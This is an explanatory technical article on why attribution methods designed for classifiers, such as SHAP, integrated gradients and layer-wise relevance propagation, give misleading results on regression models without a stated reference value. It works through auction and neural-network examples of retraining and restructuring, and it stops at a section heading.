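# Why explanation methods for classifiers transfer poorly to regression models

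## How attribution works for a classifier and what the decision boundary supplies

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of machine learning research that studies why a trained model produces a given output. Most of its methods were developed for classifiers, which sort inputs into categories, such as whether a photograph shows a cat or whether a patient has heart disease. A regression model instead predicts a quantity, such as a price, an age or an energy. Engineers, economists and chemists routinely use regression models, and to explain them they mostly apply classifier methods unchanged. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021) reviewed this practice in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models* and advised against it, although they found that it occasionally gives useful results. Understanding their reasons requires knowing how much a classifier automatically supplies to these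 methods.

### Classes, scores and the boundary

Classifiers and regression models both learn from labelled examples. *Machine Learning in Epidemiology* (Wright, Burk and colleagues, 2024) uses a dataset of 270 patients, with 13 features for each, including age, type of chest pain and the result of a thallium stress test. Each patient is labelled as having heart disease or not. Predicting this label is a binary classification task because there are two possible labels, and with more than two it would be multiclass. If the label were a real number, such as blood pressure, predicting it from the same features would be a regression task.

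Most classifiers compute a number before assigning a class. In the binary case, this number is the score, or logit, f(x), where x is the list of all feature values. A positive score means "heart disease" and a negative one means "no heart disease". A sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−f)), converts the score into the probability of heart disease. A score of 0 becomes 0.5, 2 becomes about 0.88, and −2 becomes about 0.12. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the score is exactly zero and the predicted class changes.

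The classifier contains a real-valued function, and at that level it looks just like a regression model, so the same explanation software runs on both. But zero means something different in each. The classifier's function is zero on the decision boundary, where the evidence for and against the disease balances. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, call this the state of maximal uncertainty and measure every feature's contribution relative to it. A predicted house price of zero is just a very low price, so it doesn't provide a comparable reference point.

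### Splitting a linear score

An attribution is an explanation that gives each input feature a number for its contribution to the prediction. The easiest case is a linear score,

f(x) = Σ w_i x_i + b,

with one weight w_i per feature and a constant b, the bias. Take any input x̃ at which the score is zero; this is a root point. Since f(x̃) = 0, subtracting it from f(x) changes nothing except that the bias cancels:

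f(x) = Σ w_i (x_i − x̃_i).

Each term in this sum belongs to a single feature, so the natural attribution is R_i = w_i(x_i − x̃_i). This is the difference between the feature's value and its value at the root point, multiplied by the score's sensitivity to that feature. The weights alone would give a sensitivity analysis, which for a linear model is the same for every patient.

Suppose the score is f = 2x₁ − x₂ − 1 and the input is (2, 1). The score is then 4 − 1 − 1 = 2, so the input is on the positive side of the boundary. The boundary is the line x₂ = 2x₁ − 1, and every point on it is a root point. The table gives the attributions for three of these points and for the origin, which is not on the line.

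| Compared with | Score there | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (1.2, 1.4), the nearest root point | 0 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 2 |
| (2, 3) | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (0, 0) | −1 | 4 | −1 | 3 |

Even for a classifier this simple, the split of credit between the features depends on the choice of root point. With (1, 1) as the root point, x₁ gets all the credit, and with (2, 3) it gets none. All three root points are on the boundary, and the arithmetic is correct for each. The classifier fixes the output to compare with at zero, and therefore the total credit at 2, but it leaves open which input on the boundary to compare with.

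Bach and colleagues prefer to use a root point close to x, or to average over several. Their argument is about nonlinear models, where a linear approximation around the root point is more accurate if the root point is nearby. It doesn't apply to a linear score, because the decomposition is exact at every root point. Choosing the nearest one is then a convention, though a sensible one because it changes the input as little as possible.

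The first three rows share a property called completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the quantity explained. Some papers call it conservation or efficiency. More generally, when the baseline input x′, which stands for "feature absent", is not a root point, the attributions add up to f(x) − f(x′). The last row fits this form, since 2 − (−1) = 3.

Completeness is worth having, but it is a weak requirement. Bach and colleagues give a rule that satisfies it and is still useless for most purposes. The rule divides the score among the features in proportion to the absolute size of each one's term, so every feature gets the same sign as the prediction and none can count as evidence against the class. *Beyond Shapley Values* (2025) takes a more favourable view of completeness, treating it as the critical property for an attribution because it ties the numbers to the quantity under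 study. It also argues that the exact sharing rule matters less than how one defines the model's output when some features are missing. The two positions are compatible, because completeness guarantees that an attribution sums to the right total but not that the total is divided well.

### Three ways to split a nonlinear score

Neural networks are nonlinear, so they have no single weight for each feature. Three methods that satisfy completeness appear often in work on regression.

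The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among cooperating players. Start from the baseline input and switch the features to their actual values one at a time, noting how much the output moves at each switch. The result depends on the order, so the method averages over all orders:

R_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] · ( f(x with S ∪ {i} present) − f(x with S present) ).

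Here d is the number of features, S runs over the sets of features that do not contain i, and the factor in front is the probability that exactly the members of S come before i in a random order. Completeness holds because the steps in any one order add up to f(x) − f(x′), and averaging preserves that sum. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, the popular version, which replaces missing features by an average over the data. For a linear model with independent features, SHAP gives w_i(x_i − E[x_i]), which is the root-point formula with the average input in place of the root point. The number of feature sets doubles with every added feature, so an exact calculation is usually infeasible beyond 15 or 20 features, and practitioners sample instead.

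Integrated gradients (IG) starts from the gradient, the rate at which the output changes as each feature changes. The gradient at the input itself can mislead badly. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give a one-feature network whose output climbs from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so the only feature there is gets no credit for the only change there is. Their remedy is to add up the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

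R_i = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_i (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα.

Summed over the features, the integrand is the rate at which f changes along the line, so its integral is the total change, f(x) − f(x′), as completeness requires. In practice, 20 to 300 gradient evaluations usually bring the sum of the attributions within 5% of this total, and Sundararajan and colleagues recommend checking this every time.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) uses the network's internal structure. It puts the whole output at the top and passes it back one layer at a time, with each neuron dividing what it received among the neurons that feed it:

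R_j = Σ_k ( z_jk / Σ_j z_jk ) · R_k,

where z_jk is the amount neuron j contributed to neuron k. The shares at each neuron add up to one, so nothing gets lost between layers and the total at the input equals f(x). Biases are the exception, because they take a share too. In the linear example the contributions are 4, −1 and a bias of −1. Plain LRP therefore gives the features 4 and −1, which is the last row of the table, and leaves −1 with the bias. LRP needs no baseline input and only one pass forward and one back, which makes it practical for large image networks. The reference has not gone away, though. *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2022) sets out how different LRP rules correspond to different root points inside the network. One rule divides the score in proportion to the squared weights, which amounts to choosing the nearest root point and here gives 1.6 and 0.4.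 The plainest rule corresponds to choosing zero, which in general is not a root point at all.

The Shapley value and IG agree on a linear function whenever they use the same baseline, but they can differ on other functions. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). IG gives all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller number all along the straight line between baseline and input. The Shapley value gives each feature half the credit because raising either one alone leaves the minimum at 0. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one answer over the other is somewhat subjective.

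Changing the baseline can matter just as much. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) illustrates this with the product x₁·x₂ at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), both methods split the credit evenly. From (1, 0), IG gives all the credit to x₂ because only x₂ changes. Each attribution is correct for its own baseline. Sarpong and Commey conclude that an attribution means little unless its author reports the baseline, the method's other settings and the exact output being explained, whether a logit, a probability or a regression output.

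### What comes free with a classifier

People who explain classifiers have often been able to leave some of this unstated, because several of the questions have default answers for a classifier.

The most important default that the decision boundary supplies is the contrast. "Why does the network predict a cat?" means "why a cat and not no cat?", and the score's distance from zero measures that contrast. *XpertAI* (Letzgus, Müller and Montavon, 2024) calls the boundary a natural reference point for the explanation. The boundary also gives the signs a plain meaning, since a positive attribution is evidence for the class and a negative one is evidence against it. Often it suggests a baseline input too. Sundararajan and colleagues use a black image for object recognition because it contains no objects and the network's score for it is close to zero. With such a baseline x′, f(x) − f(x′) is nearly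 f(x), so one can read the attributions as shares of the output without thinking about the baseline.

Users also already know something about the classes, so they start with a fair idea of what a reasonable explanation would look like. Anyone looking at a heat map for "cat" knows roughly where the cat is and can tell when the highlighted region is wrong. In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) examined a network that tells waterbirds from landbirds, trained on photographs in which each kind mostly appears in its own habitat. Their attribution maps put 46% of the prediction score, on average, on the background. A user can see that this is a problem without being an expert on birds. The reliance on background did hurt the network, whose accuracy fell from 98% to 41%, worse than chance, when the birds appeared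 in the wrong habitat. This kind of check has limits, because something outside the object can be legitimate evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues point to a cabbage butterfly whose attributions fall partly on the leaf, which may be a good clue to a butterfly.

Finally, the output gives some indication of confidence. In the linear example, a score of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88 and a score of 0.1 to 0.52, so a user who sees 0.52 knows that the decision was close. Class probabilities may not be reliable, but the classifier does provide them, and it computes them from the same score that the attribution divides up.

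The contrast is less secure when there are more than two classes. A multiclass network computes one logit per class, and a softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that depend only on the differences between them. Logits of 5, 3 and 1 give probabilities of about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, and so do logits of 105, 103 and 101. An explanation of the first class's logit would have to account for 5 in one case and 105 in the other, although the two predictions are identical. Setpal and Liu prove a stronger version for image attribution maps, showing that adding any one pattern to every class's map leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged. A logit of zero in such a network therefore does not mark a decision boundary. The binary case avoids this problem because its single score is already a comparison between the two classes.

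The fix is to add the comparison between classes back explicitly. Setpal and Liu subtract the map of a competing class, or the average map over all classes. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) attributes the margin between the logits of a target class and one named alternative. Another option is to start from the softmax output, which compares the class with all the others together. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) reimplemented a method of this kind, corrected parts of it, and got good results on vision transformers as well. With a thousand classes, "why a husky?" and "why a husky and not a wolf?" are different questions, and somebody has to choose which to ask. But the choice is from a finite list of classes whose names people understand.

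A regression model has no such list. Letzgus and colleagues point out that it also has no decision boundary to explain against, so the user has to include a reference value in the question. They add that its output, unlike a classifier's, does not also measure the model's uncertainty, and that the output is not a class everyone recognises but a single, highly aggregated number, often with a physical or monetary unit, whose meaning depends on the application.

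## Why a regression prediction needs a stated reference value

Suppose a regression model predicts 60. A user might ask why the output is above 0 or why it is above 50, and the answers can differ because the features that raise the prediction from 0 to 50 may not be the ones that raise it from 50 to 60. In *XpertAI*, Letzgus and colleagues give the example of a model that rates Spanish red wines. Price was by far the most important feature for telling excellent wines from bad ones, but it hardly mattered for telling excellent wines from good ones. Regression has no decision boundary to determine the comparison, so someone has to choose a reference value for every query.

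Anyone who applies a classifier method unchanged usually gets an answer to the first question. LRP explains the whole of f(x), which is the distance from zero, and IG and the Shapley value explain nearly the same amount when the baseline input has an output near zero. For a house price or an energy, coarse effects that nobody was asking about can dominate that total. This is why Letzgus and colleagues, in their earlier review, ask for a reference value, written ỹ, as in "why does this item cost 1,200 dollars and not its usual 1,000?" The function to explain becomes

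g(x) = f(x) − ỹ,

and the attributions now have to add up to g(x), which is 200 dollars in this case. Getting the total right takes one subtraction. Dividing it is harder, because the features' shares can change with ỹ too.

### An auction with two bidders

Letzgus and colleagues illustrate the need for a reference value with an auction. Two bidders offer 1,100 and 900, and the item sells for the higher bid, so f(P₁, P₂) = max(P₁, P₂) = 1,100. Letzgus and colleagues explain in words that each bidder contributes roughly half of the price relative to a reference value of zero, but only the first bidder contributes relative to a base price of 1,000. These contributions can be calculated with Shapley values.

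The baseline input here is an auction without bids, (0, 0). If the first bidder is added first, the price rises from 0 to 1,100 and the second bidder adds nothing. If the second bidder is added first, the price rises to 900 and the first bidder adds the remaining 200. Averaging over the two orders attributes (1,100 + 200)/2 = 650 to the first bidder and (0 + 900)/2 = 450 to the second.

If the seller will keep the item unless somebody bids more than 1,000, the relevant quantity is the clipped function max(0, g), the amount by which the price exceeds this reference value, or zero if it doesn't. The first bidder alone brings this to 100, and the second alone brings it to 0. In either order, the first bidder adds 100 and the second adds nothing. With a base price of 800, the first bidder alone is worth 300 and the second alone 100. Averaged over the two orders, the first bidder contributes (300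 + 200)/2 = 250 and the second (0 + 100)/2 = 50.

| Reference value | Amount to explain | First bidder | Second bidder | First bidder's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,100 | 650 | 450 | 59% |
| 800 | 300 | 250 | 50 | 83% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 100% |

Each row is a correct answer to a different question, but the choice of row has consequences. Letzgus and colleagues imagine a seller who then divides each bidder's credit among the bidder's demographic features to decide where to advertise the next auction. If the base price were 1,000, a seller using the first row would credit 41% of the price to someone who was never going to buy.

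### Correcting the answer afterwards

The two obvious ways to adjust an explanation computed against zero for a different reference value both give wrong attributions. For ỹ = 1,000, the correct values for the bidders are 100 and 0. Scaling every attribution by g(x)/f(x), which is 100/1,100 here, gives about 59 and 41. Subtracting an equal share of ỹ from each gives 650 − 500 = 150 and 450 − 500 = −50. Each pair adds up to 100, so a check for completeness would not catch either mistake.

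Scaling fails because it keeps the old 59% share, which wrongly assumes that a feature's share is the same at every output level. Equal subtraction fails less predictably. In this auction, it is exactly right for any reference value up to 900. For ỹ = 800, for example, it correctly gives credits of 250 and 50. Above 900, the second bidder should get no credit, but the formula keeps subtracting and gives that bidder a negative credit.

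Letzgus and colleagues tested both corrections on five small datasets with 4 to 13 features. They corrected LRP explanations of a neural network and compared them with Shapley values of the clipped function. They scaled the error so that random attributions with the right total would score 1. The scaled explanations had errors between 0.21 and 0.83. Equal subtraction did far worse. On a dataset where the target is the largest of eight numbers, its error was about 1 for the lowest reference value, 5 for the middle one and 23 for the highest. Some of the error must come from the difference between LRP and the Shapley value, which no correction would remove, but that difference can hardly explain why the error grows more than twentyfold as the reference value rises.

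### Asking a yes-or-no question instead

Letzgus and colleagues object to turning the problem back into classification, where a seller would ask whether the price is above 1,000 and use methods designed for that kind of question. They argue that a decision boundary gives too little information about the function behind it. They list three functions of the price P that reach 1,000 at the same point and therefore share a boundary: P itself, tanh(P − 1000) + 1000, and P²/1000. At P = 1,100, these exceed 1,000 by about 100, 1 and 210. A classifier that only has to predict the correct side of the boundary could have learned any of them, and the amount an attribution divides up depends on which one it learned.

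In the original auction, this distorts only the amounts, because the second bidder gets nothing under all three functions. The shares also become wrong once both bids exceed the base price. If the second bid rises to 1,050, the Shapley values for the clipped price are 75 and 25. The tanh function has already flattened out by 1,050, so each bidder gets half a unit and they look equally important, although one bid twice as far above the base price as the other. With P²/1000, the values are about 159 and 51, so the proportions are nearly right but the amounts are more than double what they should be.

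The same objection applies to sorting the outputs into bins, a common way of estimating ages from photographs of faces. Narrower bins reduce the problem, but the distances between bins are still lost, however many bins there are. A yes-or-no question is still the right one for a user who faces a yes-or-no decision, such as a seller who only cares whether the item sells.

### Many inputs share one output

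The reference value ỹ fixes the total to be attributed to the inputs. The Shapley value and IG also need a baseline input, preferably a root point of g = f − ỹ, and subtracting ỹ moves the root points. In the auction, (0, 0) is a root point of f, but for ỹ = 1,000, g(0, 0) = −1,000. The new root points are the infinitely many auctions in which the higher bid is exactly 1,000.

Reference auctions with the same price of 1,000 can lead to different explanations. Compared with an auction where the bids were (1,000, 900), only the first bid has changed, so the first bidder gets credit for the whole 100. Compared with (0, 1,000), the Shapley values are 150 and −50, because the second bidder's drop to 900 would have lowered the price if the first had not bid more. Compared with (950, 1,000), they are 125 and −25. Equal subtraction also produced 150 and −50, which was a mistake there, but these values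 are correct when the comparison is specifically with (0, 1,000).

Image classifiers can use a black image as a baseline, but regression models usually work on tables of measurements, which have no obvious counterpart. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out that such data rarely has a neutral input, and that choosing zero, the mean or the median can change the attributions fundamentally. Hama, Mase and Owen (2022), in *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models*, repeat an earlier warning that zero would be a bad baseline for blood sugar. *OperatorSHAP* (2026), which explains models that predict physical fields, recommends a mean baseline for quantities that cannot be zero, such as density and permeability. For one simulated flow through a porous material, the zero and mean baselines gave very different attributions but no meaningful difference in faithfulness scores, so a good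 score is not evidence that the user picked the right baseline.

Letzgus and colleagues expect that averaging over several root points would reduce the bias from choosing just one, but not remove it, and would take much more computation. In *The Explanation Game*, Merrick and Taly (2019) proved that explaining a prediction against a distribution of reference inputs gives the average of the Shapley values against each input separately. The computation needed to find that average directly therefore grows in proportion to the number of reference inputs, and a small number may give an imprecise estimate. Merrick and Taly explained a prediction of 210 bike rentals in a certain hour. With 100 random reference inputs, the estimated contribution of the hour of the day was −10 rentals, with a 95% confidence interval from −36 to 15, so its sign was uncertain. Using the whole test set narrowed the interval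 to between 0.0 and 5.1. The standard software for this method issued a warning above 100 reference inputs.

Clipping avoids the search for new root points. Since max(0, −1,000) = 0, the old root point (0, 0) is also a root point of the clipped function, so it could remain the baseline in the auction example. This works only when 0 ≤ ỹ ≤ f(x). If the seller asks why the price was only 1,100 and not 1,500, the clipped function is zero at the actual bids, so there is nothing to divide among them. If ỹ is negative, the function's value at the old root point is above the reference value, and clipping doesn't bring the difference to zero. A mirrored version, min(0, g), covers the case f(x) ≤ ỹ ≤ 0. Neither version can explain why a positive quantity is lower than expected, which people often ask about a price or a power output.

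Clipping can also distort the explanation, although Letzgus and colleagues consider this bias less serious than the bias from picking a new root point. Suppose a price is the sum of two components, 900 and 200, and the reference value is 1,000. Neither component exceeds 1,000 alone, so an explanation of the clipped function attributes 50 to each, even though one is more than four times as large. The equal split can be defended because both components were needed to exceed 1,000. But the original price is a plain sum, so the interaction comes entirely from the clipping.

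### What SHAP's average prediction already provides

A serious objection is that many users never ask "why above 0?". SHAP fills in missing features from background data, so its attributions add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for that data. The background is usually a random sample of the training data, which makes the reference value roughly the average output. Users get a sensible number in the right unit without having to think about it.

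LRP, and methods whose baseline has an output near zero, explain a prediction relative to zero by default, but SHAP does not. SHAP's users can also change the reference value by supplying different background data, and Merrick and Taly argued that they should do so deliberately. To explain why an essay got a B+, they say, it should be compared with essays that got an A− rather than with all the essays. They tested this on a model that predicts loan defaults, using an applicant whom the model had rejected. When they compared the applicant with all applicants, the contributions of credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio were each zero to two decimal places. When they compared the applicant with accepted applicants only, each of the three contributed 0.02 or 0.03 to a score of 0.28. Since this model was a classifier, the example also shows that a default comparison can be a poor choice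 even when a model has a decision boundary.

*A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution* (Hentschel, 2026) turns the idea into a procedure that works with existing SHAP software. The user runs the model on the training data, keeps a fixed number of observations whose predictions are closest to the reference value, and then shifts this window slightly to bring its average prediction as close as possible to that value. Hentschel uses the average prediction as the reference value, but the same steps work for any other level the user finds meaningful.

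Hentschel's worked example shows how much Shapley values depend on the choice of background. The model is f = (x₁ − 1)² + x₂, with two independent features, each with mean zero and standard deviation one. The average prediction is 2, but the prediction for the average input is only 1 because the model is nonlinear. Since the two terms are added, each feature's Shapley value is its own term minus that term's average over the background. The table applies this formula to the input (−1, 0), where the prediction is 4, using the backgrounds from his example.

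| Background | Average prediction there | Credit to x₁ | Credit to x₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average input | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The whole population | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| One artificial input with prediction 2 | 2 | 3.62 | −1.62 | 2 |
| 101 observations with predictions near 2 | 2 | 2.56 | −0.56 | 2 |

The average input gives the wrong total for a comparison with the average prediction. The other three backgrounds agree on the reference value and the total but divide the total differently among the features. In the last row, x₂ gets negative credit because observations with predictions near 2 tend to have an x₂ of about 0.56, while this input has an x₂ of 0. Sampling can also shift the reference value. In Hentschel's example, a random sample of 100 observations had an average prediction of 2.17, so a user who supplied that sample to SHAP would unintentionally be explaining predictions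 relative to 2.17.

Hentschel's companion paper, *Canonical Integrated Gradients* (2026), applies the same approach to IG and describes averaging over all the data as "right gap, wrong allocation". That verdict depends on his choice of target, because the second row of the table is a good answer for someone who wants to compare with a randomly drawn case. The example does show that a reference value alone doesn't determine an explanation. The auction shows this too. Suppose each bidder won half of the past auctions that sold for 1,000, with losing bids below 900. Using those auctions as the background gives the two bidders 125 and −25, whereas the clipped function gives them 100 and 0. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) extends the point to the common shortcut of replacing the background data with a few cluster centres to save time. Users who do this are estimating different Shapley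 values, not just estimating the same ones less precisely.

A broad background can also hide large effects. In Merrick and Taly's bike-rental example, the hour of the day had an average attribution of 3 rentals, compared with 47 for the temperature. Yet the hour had the largest attribution in more than 60% of the individual comparisons. Its attributions were positive against some reference inputs and negative against others, so they mostly cancelled out in the average. A background with predictions near ỹ doesn't necessarily prevent this, because very different inputs can have the same prediction. Merrick and Taly recommend looking at the spread of the attributions before relying on the average.

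The average prediction may also not be what the user wants to compare with. Hentschel defends it as the natural choice because it uses no information about the particular case, which is a good argument for a default. But the seller with a base price of 1,000 does have such information, and Letzgus and colleagues say that no general recommendation is possible because the right reference value depends on the user's question and knowledge of the field. *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes* (2026) deals with analysts who need to explain why a forecast changed between two runs. If they use a broad background, they explain the gap to an expected forecast instead of the gap between the runs. Because they are asking about the change from the first run, its inputs should be the baseline and its forecast the reference value.

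Hama and colleagues point out that comparing two actual cases can be useful even when their outputs are nearly equal. If last week's bids were 900 and 1,100 and this week's are 1,100 and 900, the price is still 1,100, but the bidders' Shapley values are 100 and −100. Someone who stated only the reference value, 1,100, and used the clipped function would get zero for both bidders.

Choosing background data near ỹ also has practical limits. If there are few observations at that level, the user has to widen the window, and Hentschel advises reporting how far the background's average prediction is from ỹ. The software also builds artificial inputs by combining some features of the case at hand with others from the background, and these combinations can be unrealistic even when the background data is realistic.

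LRP does not use background data, so a user cannot set the reference value ỹ by choosing that data. Subtracting ỹ from a neural network's output changes only the bias of the last layer, and LRP returns essentially the same attributions as before plus an unexplained remainder. Letzgus and colleagues therefore retrain the network or restructure its last layers before applying LRP.

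## How a reference value is built into a neural network's explanation

Retraining and restructuring are needed because lowering the last layer's bias by ỹ barely changes an LRP explanation. In most regression networks, this layer computes

y = Σ a_j w_j + b,

where a_j is the activation of hidden neuron j (the number it outputs for the current input), w_j is that neuron's weight and b is the bias.

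### Why lowering the bias changes so little

Letzgus and colleagues write the auction with bids of 1,100 and 900 as a small network. The higher of two positive bids equals half their sum plus half the gap between them, so three hidden neurons are enough:

a₁ = (P₁ + P₂)⁺, a₂ = (P₁ − P₂)⁺, a₃ = (P₂ − P₁)⁺,

f = ½a₁ + ½a₂ + ½a₃.

The superscript + turns negative numbers into zero. Neurons that do this are called rectified linear units (ReLUs). The activations are 2,000, 200 and 0, so the neurons contribute 1,000, 100 and 0 to the price. The first neuron represents a coarse effect, the general level of the bids, and supplies 91% of the output. The second represents a fine effect, the first bidder's lead over the other.

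For ỹ = 1,000, the bias drops from 0 to −1,000 and the output from 1,100 to 100, while the activations and weights stay the same. The attributions now depend on how LRP treats biases. If the bias receives a share of the output like any neuron, the first neuron gets (1,000/100) × 100 = 1,000, the second gets 100, and the bias gets −1,000. Both neurons pass on the same relevance as before, so the input features' attributions don't change. The only change is the −1,000 assigned to the bias, which remains unexplained.

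Some versions of LRP leave biases out of the division. They split the 100 between the two active neurons in the ratio 1,000 to 100, which gives 91 and 9. Every attribution further down shrinks by the same factor, as it does with the scaling correction. Either way, the coarse neuron gets 91% of what the neurons receive, although the seller chose a reference value of 1,000 to remove the general price level from the question.

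The hidden layer therefore has to change too. Letzgus and colleagues call the original layer insufficiently disentangled, meaning that it doesn't separate the small variations around ỹ from the large effects that bring the output up to ỹ.

### Retraining

Retraining produces a second network, ĝ, that outputs f(x) − ỹ and has learned hidden neurons suited to that task. In their benchmark, Letzgus and colleagues start it from the original network's weights. Training minimises

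E(θ) = Σ_n ( ĝ(x_n; θ) − g(x_n) )² · 1{τ⁻ ≤ g(x_n) ≤ τ⁺},

where θ stands for all the weights and biases of ĝ, n runs over the training examples, and g(x_n) is the original prediction minus ỹ. The last factor is 1 when g(x_n) lies between τ⁻ and τ⁺ and 0 otherwise, so examples outside this band don't count. A seller with a base price of 1,000 might set the band from −200 to 300 and train only on auctions with predicted prices between 800 and 1,300. A narrow band makes the network concentrate on the relevant range but leaves it with less data. Letzgus and colleagues recommend dropping distant examples only as long as the network still generalises well.

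Training can find a trivial solution by lowering the last bias by ỹ, which reduces the error to zero but does not improve the explanation. Letzgus and colleagues therefore freeze this bias at its original value or add a penalty to the objective. With b fixed, the weighted activations have to fall by ỹ for every input, so the layers below must adapt. They also suggest freezing the early layers, or freezing all the weights and training only the biases below the top layer. None of these measures guarantees a useful result, because a hidden neuron with the same activation for every input acts like a bias, and the network could use it to learn the same shortcut.

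Retraining works with any architecture and keeps the unit of the output. Its main weakness is that it explains ĝ, while the user asked about f. Two networks can make the same predictions for different reasons. Machine learning researchers call a prediction that is right for the wrong reasons a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. If the retraining data is too limited, ĝ may pick up a misleading cue that f never used. ĝ may also drop a misleading cue that f does use, which is arguably worse for someone checking a model because the explanation then won't reveal the fault.

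Similar accuracy doesn't rule this out. In Letzgus and colleagues' molecule experiments, two networks with average errors of 0.017 and 0.015 electronvolts predicted energy changes of 1.45 and 2.46 electronvolts for the same artificially stretched bond. In *XpertAI*, Letzgus and colleagues add a safeguard for a related method that replaces only the top of the network. They train the replacement to match the original both with all of its input activations intact and with some randomly switched off. A replacement that relied on different neurons from the original would make visible errors. They also advise using the simplest replacement that fits.

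Retraining also requires suitable training data, which privacy rules may make unavailable, and a new training run for every reference value. Someone who knows the reference value in advance can avoid training a second network by fixing the first network's output bias at ỹ before training it. Hofmann, Goltermann and colleagues (2025), in *The utility of explainable AI for MRI analysis*, used this design for networks that estimate a person's age from a brain scan. They fixed the bias at the mean age in their data, about 57 years, so the neurons only had to supply the difference. They could then read positive relevance as evidence for an age above the mean and negative relevance as evidence for one below it. The networks they explained had average errors of 4.1 and 4.3 years. Across 1,855 participants, the relevance in different brain regions correlated with known signs of ageing, most strongly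 with the volume of the fluid-filled ventricles (r = 0.69).

The signs show whether a brain looks older or younger than average only if LRP leaves the average age of 57 in the bias term. However, Hofmann and colleagues also write that the relevance adds up to the age estimate itself. If it did, the attributions for a brain with an estimated age of 40 would add up to +40 instead of −17, and the positive total would wrongly suggest an older-than-average brain. Anyone who copies this design should check which total their software produces.

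### Restructuring

Restructuring rewrites the network's last two layers in two steps without changing the function it has learned. These layers must be a ReLU layer followed by a linear one.

The first step moves ỹ from the bias to the neurons. Each neuron gets a reference activation ã_j, chosen so that Σ ã_j w_j = ỹ. It follows that

y − ỹ = Σ (a_j − ã_j) w_j + b.

The bias is back at its original value, and each neuron now contributes according to its distance from its own reference. But this is one equation with as many unknowns as there are neurons, so the user again faces many possible root points, this time in the hidden layer. Letzgus and colleagues choose among them with a rule they call flooding:

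ã_j = (a_j − t)⁺,

with the same t for every neuron and t set so that the equation holds. When t is positive, what remains of each activation is the smaller of a_j and t, so the rule amounts to a cap. Neurons with large activations, which Letzgus and colleagues take to represent coarse effects, lose most of their influence, and neurons below the cap keep all of theirs.

In the auction, solving ½(2,000 − t) + ½(200 − t) = 1,000 gives t = 100. The reference activations are therefore 1,900, 100 and 0, which differ from the original activations by 100, 100 and 0. Multiplying these differences by the weights of ½ gives contributions of 50 each for the coarse and fine neurons. The coarse neuron's share of the explained amount falls from 91% to 50%.

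The second step is necessary because each neuron now outputs a ReLU minus a constant, which standard LRP rules don't cover. Three ordinary ReLUs can do the same job. If z is the weighted input of the neuron and ρ is the ReLU function,

ρ(z) − ã = ρ(z − ã) + ρ(−z) − ρ(ã − z).

For the coarse neuron, z = 2,000 and ã = 1,900, so the right-hand side is 100 + 0 − 0. If the bids had added up to only 1,500, it would be 0 + 0 − 400, which is also correct. The software makes three copies of each neuron, multiplies their incoming weights by 1, −1 and −1, adds −ã, 0 and ã to their biases, and multiplies their outgoing weights by 1, 1 and −1. A layer of 256 neurons becomes one of 768. The new network outputs exactly f(x) − ỹ for every input, so it cannot have learned a different strategy. Because t depends on the activations, the software has to repeat the procedure for each input and each reference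 value. A network with several outputs needs a separate restructuring for each one.

LRP needs a rule for the lower layer to pass relevance from the neurons to the bidders. In their benchmark, Letzgus and colleagues use LRP-γ, which adds γ times each positive weight to that weight before dividing the relevance. They report that larger values of γ bring the explanations closer to Shapley values. The table compares flooding with two other reference activations that also satisfy Σ ã_j w_j = ỹ, applying this rule to the auction with their setting of γ = 2.5 and leaving biases out of the division.

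| Reference activations | Coarse neuron's share | First bidder | Second bidder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,818, 182 and 0 (proportional to the activations) | 91% | 62 | 38 |
| 1,900, 100 and 0 (flooding) | 50% | 93 | 7 |
| 2,000, 0 and 0 (coarse neuron removed) | 0% | 131 | −31 |

The Shapley values of the clipped function are 100 and 0, so flooding comes closest. The proportional choice reproduces the scaling correction. Flooding is still a heuristic because it assumes that coarse effects appear as large activations of single neurons, which does not follow from the equation for ã.

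The result also depends heavily on the LRP rule. With γ = 0, the flooded network would give the bidders about 300 and −200. If the rule also assigned a share to the biases, restructuring would have no effect. LRP would then be equivalent to multiplying each input by its gradient, and subtracting a constant from a function doesn't change its gradient, however the neurons are arranged. Restructuring can therefore help only with a different rule.

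*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the implicit root points in the lower layers can matter. The simplest LRP rule compares all of a neuron's inputs with zero. The α1β0 rule passes relevance only along positive contributions, so its reference keeps the opposing inputs at their actual values. LRP-γ lies between the two. The researchers compared these rules on a network that forecasts a chaotic system with three variables. Although Higgs and colleagues changed the rule in just one layer, the attributions from LRP-γ had a correlation of 0.95 with input times gradient, while those from α1β0 had a correlation of only 0.68. A user who builds ỹ into the top of a network therefore also chooses references for the lower layers, perhaps without noticing, by picking a rule for them.

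### The benchmark on five small datasets

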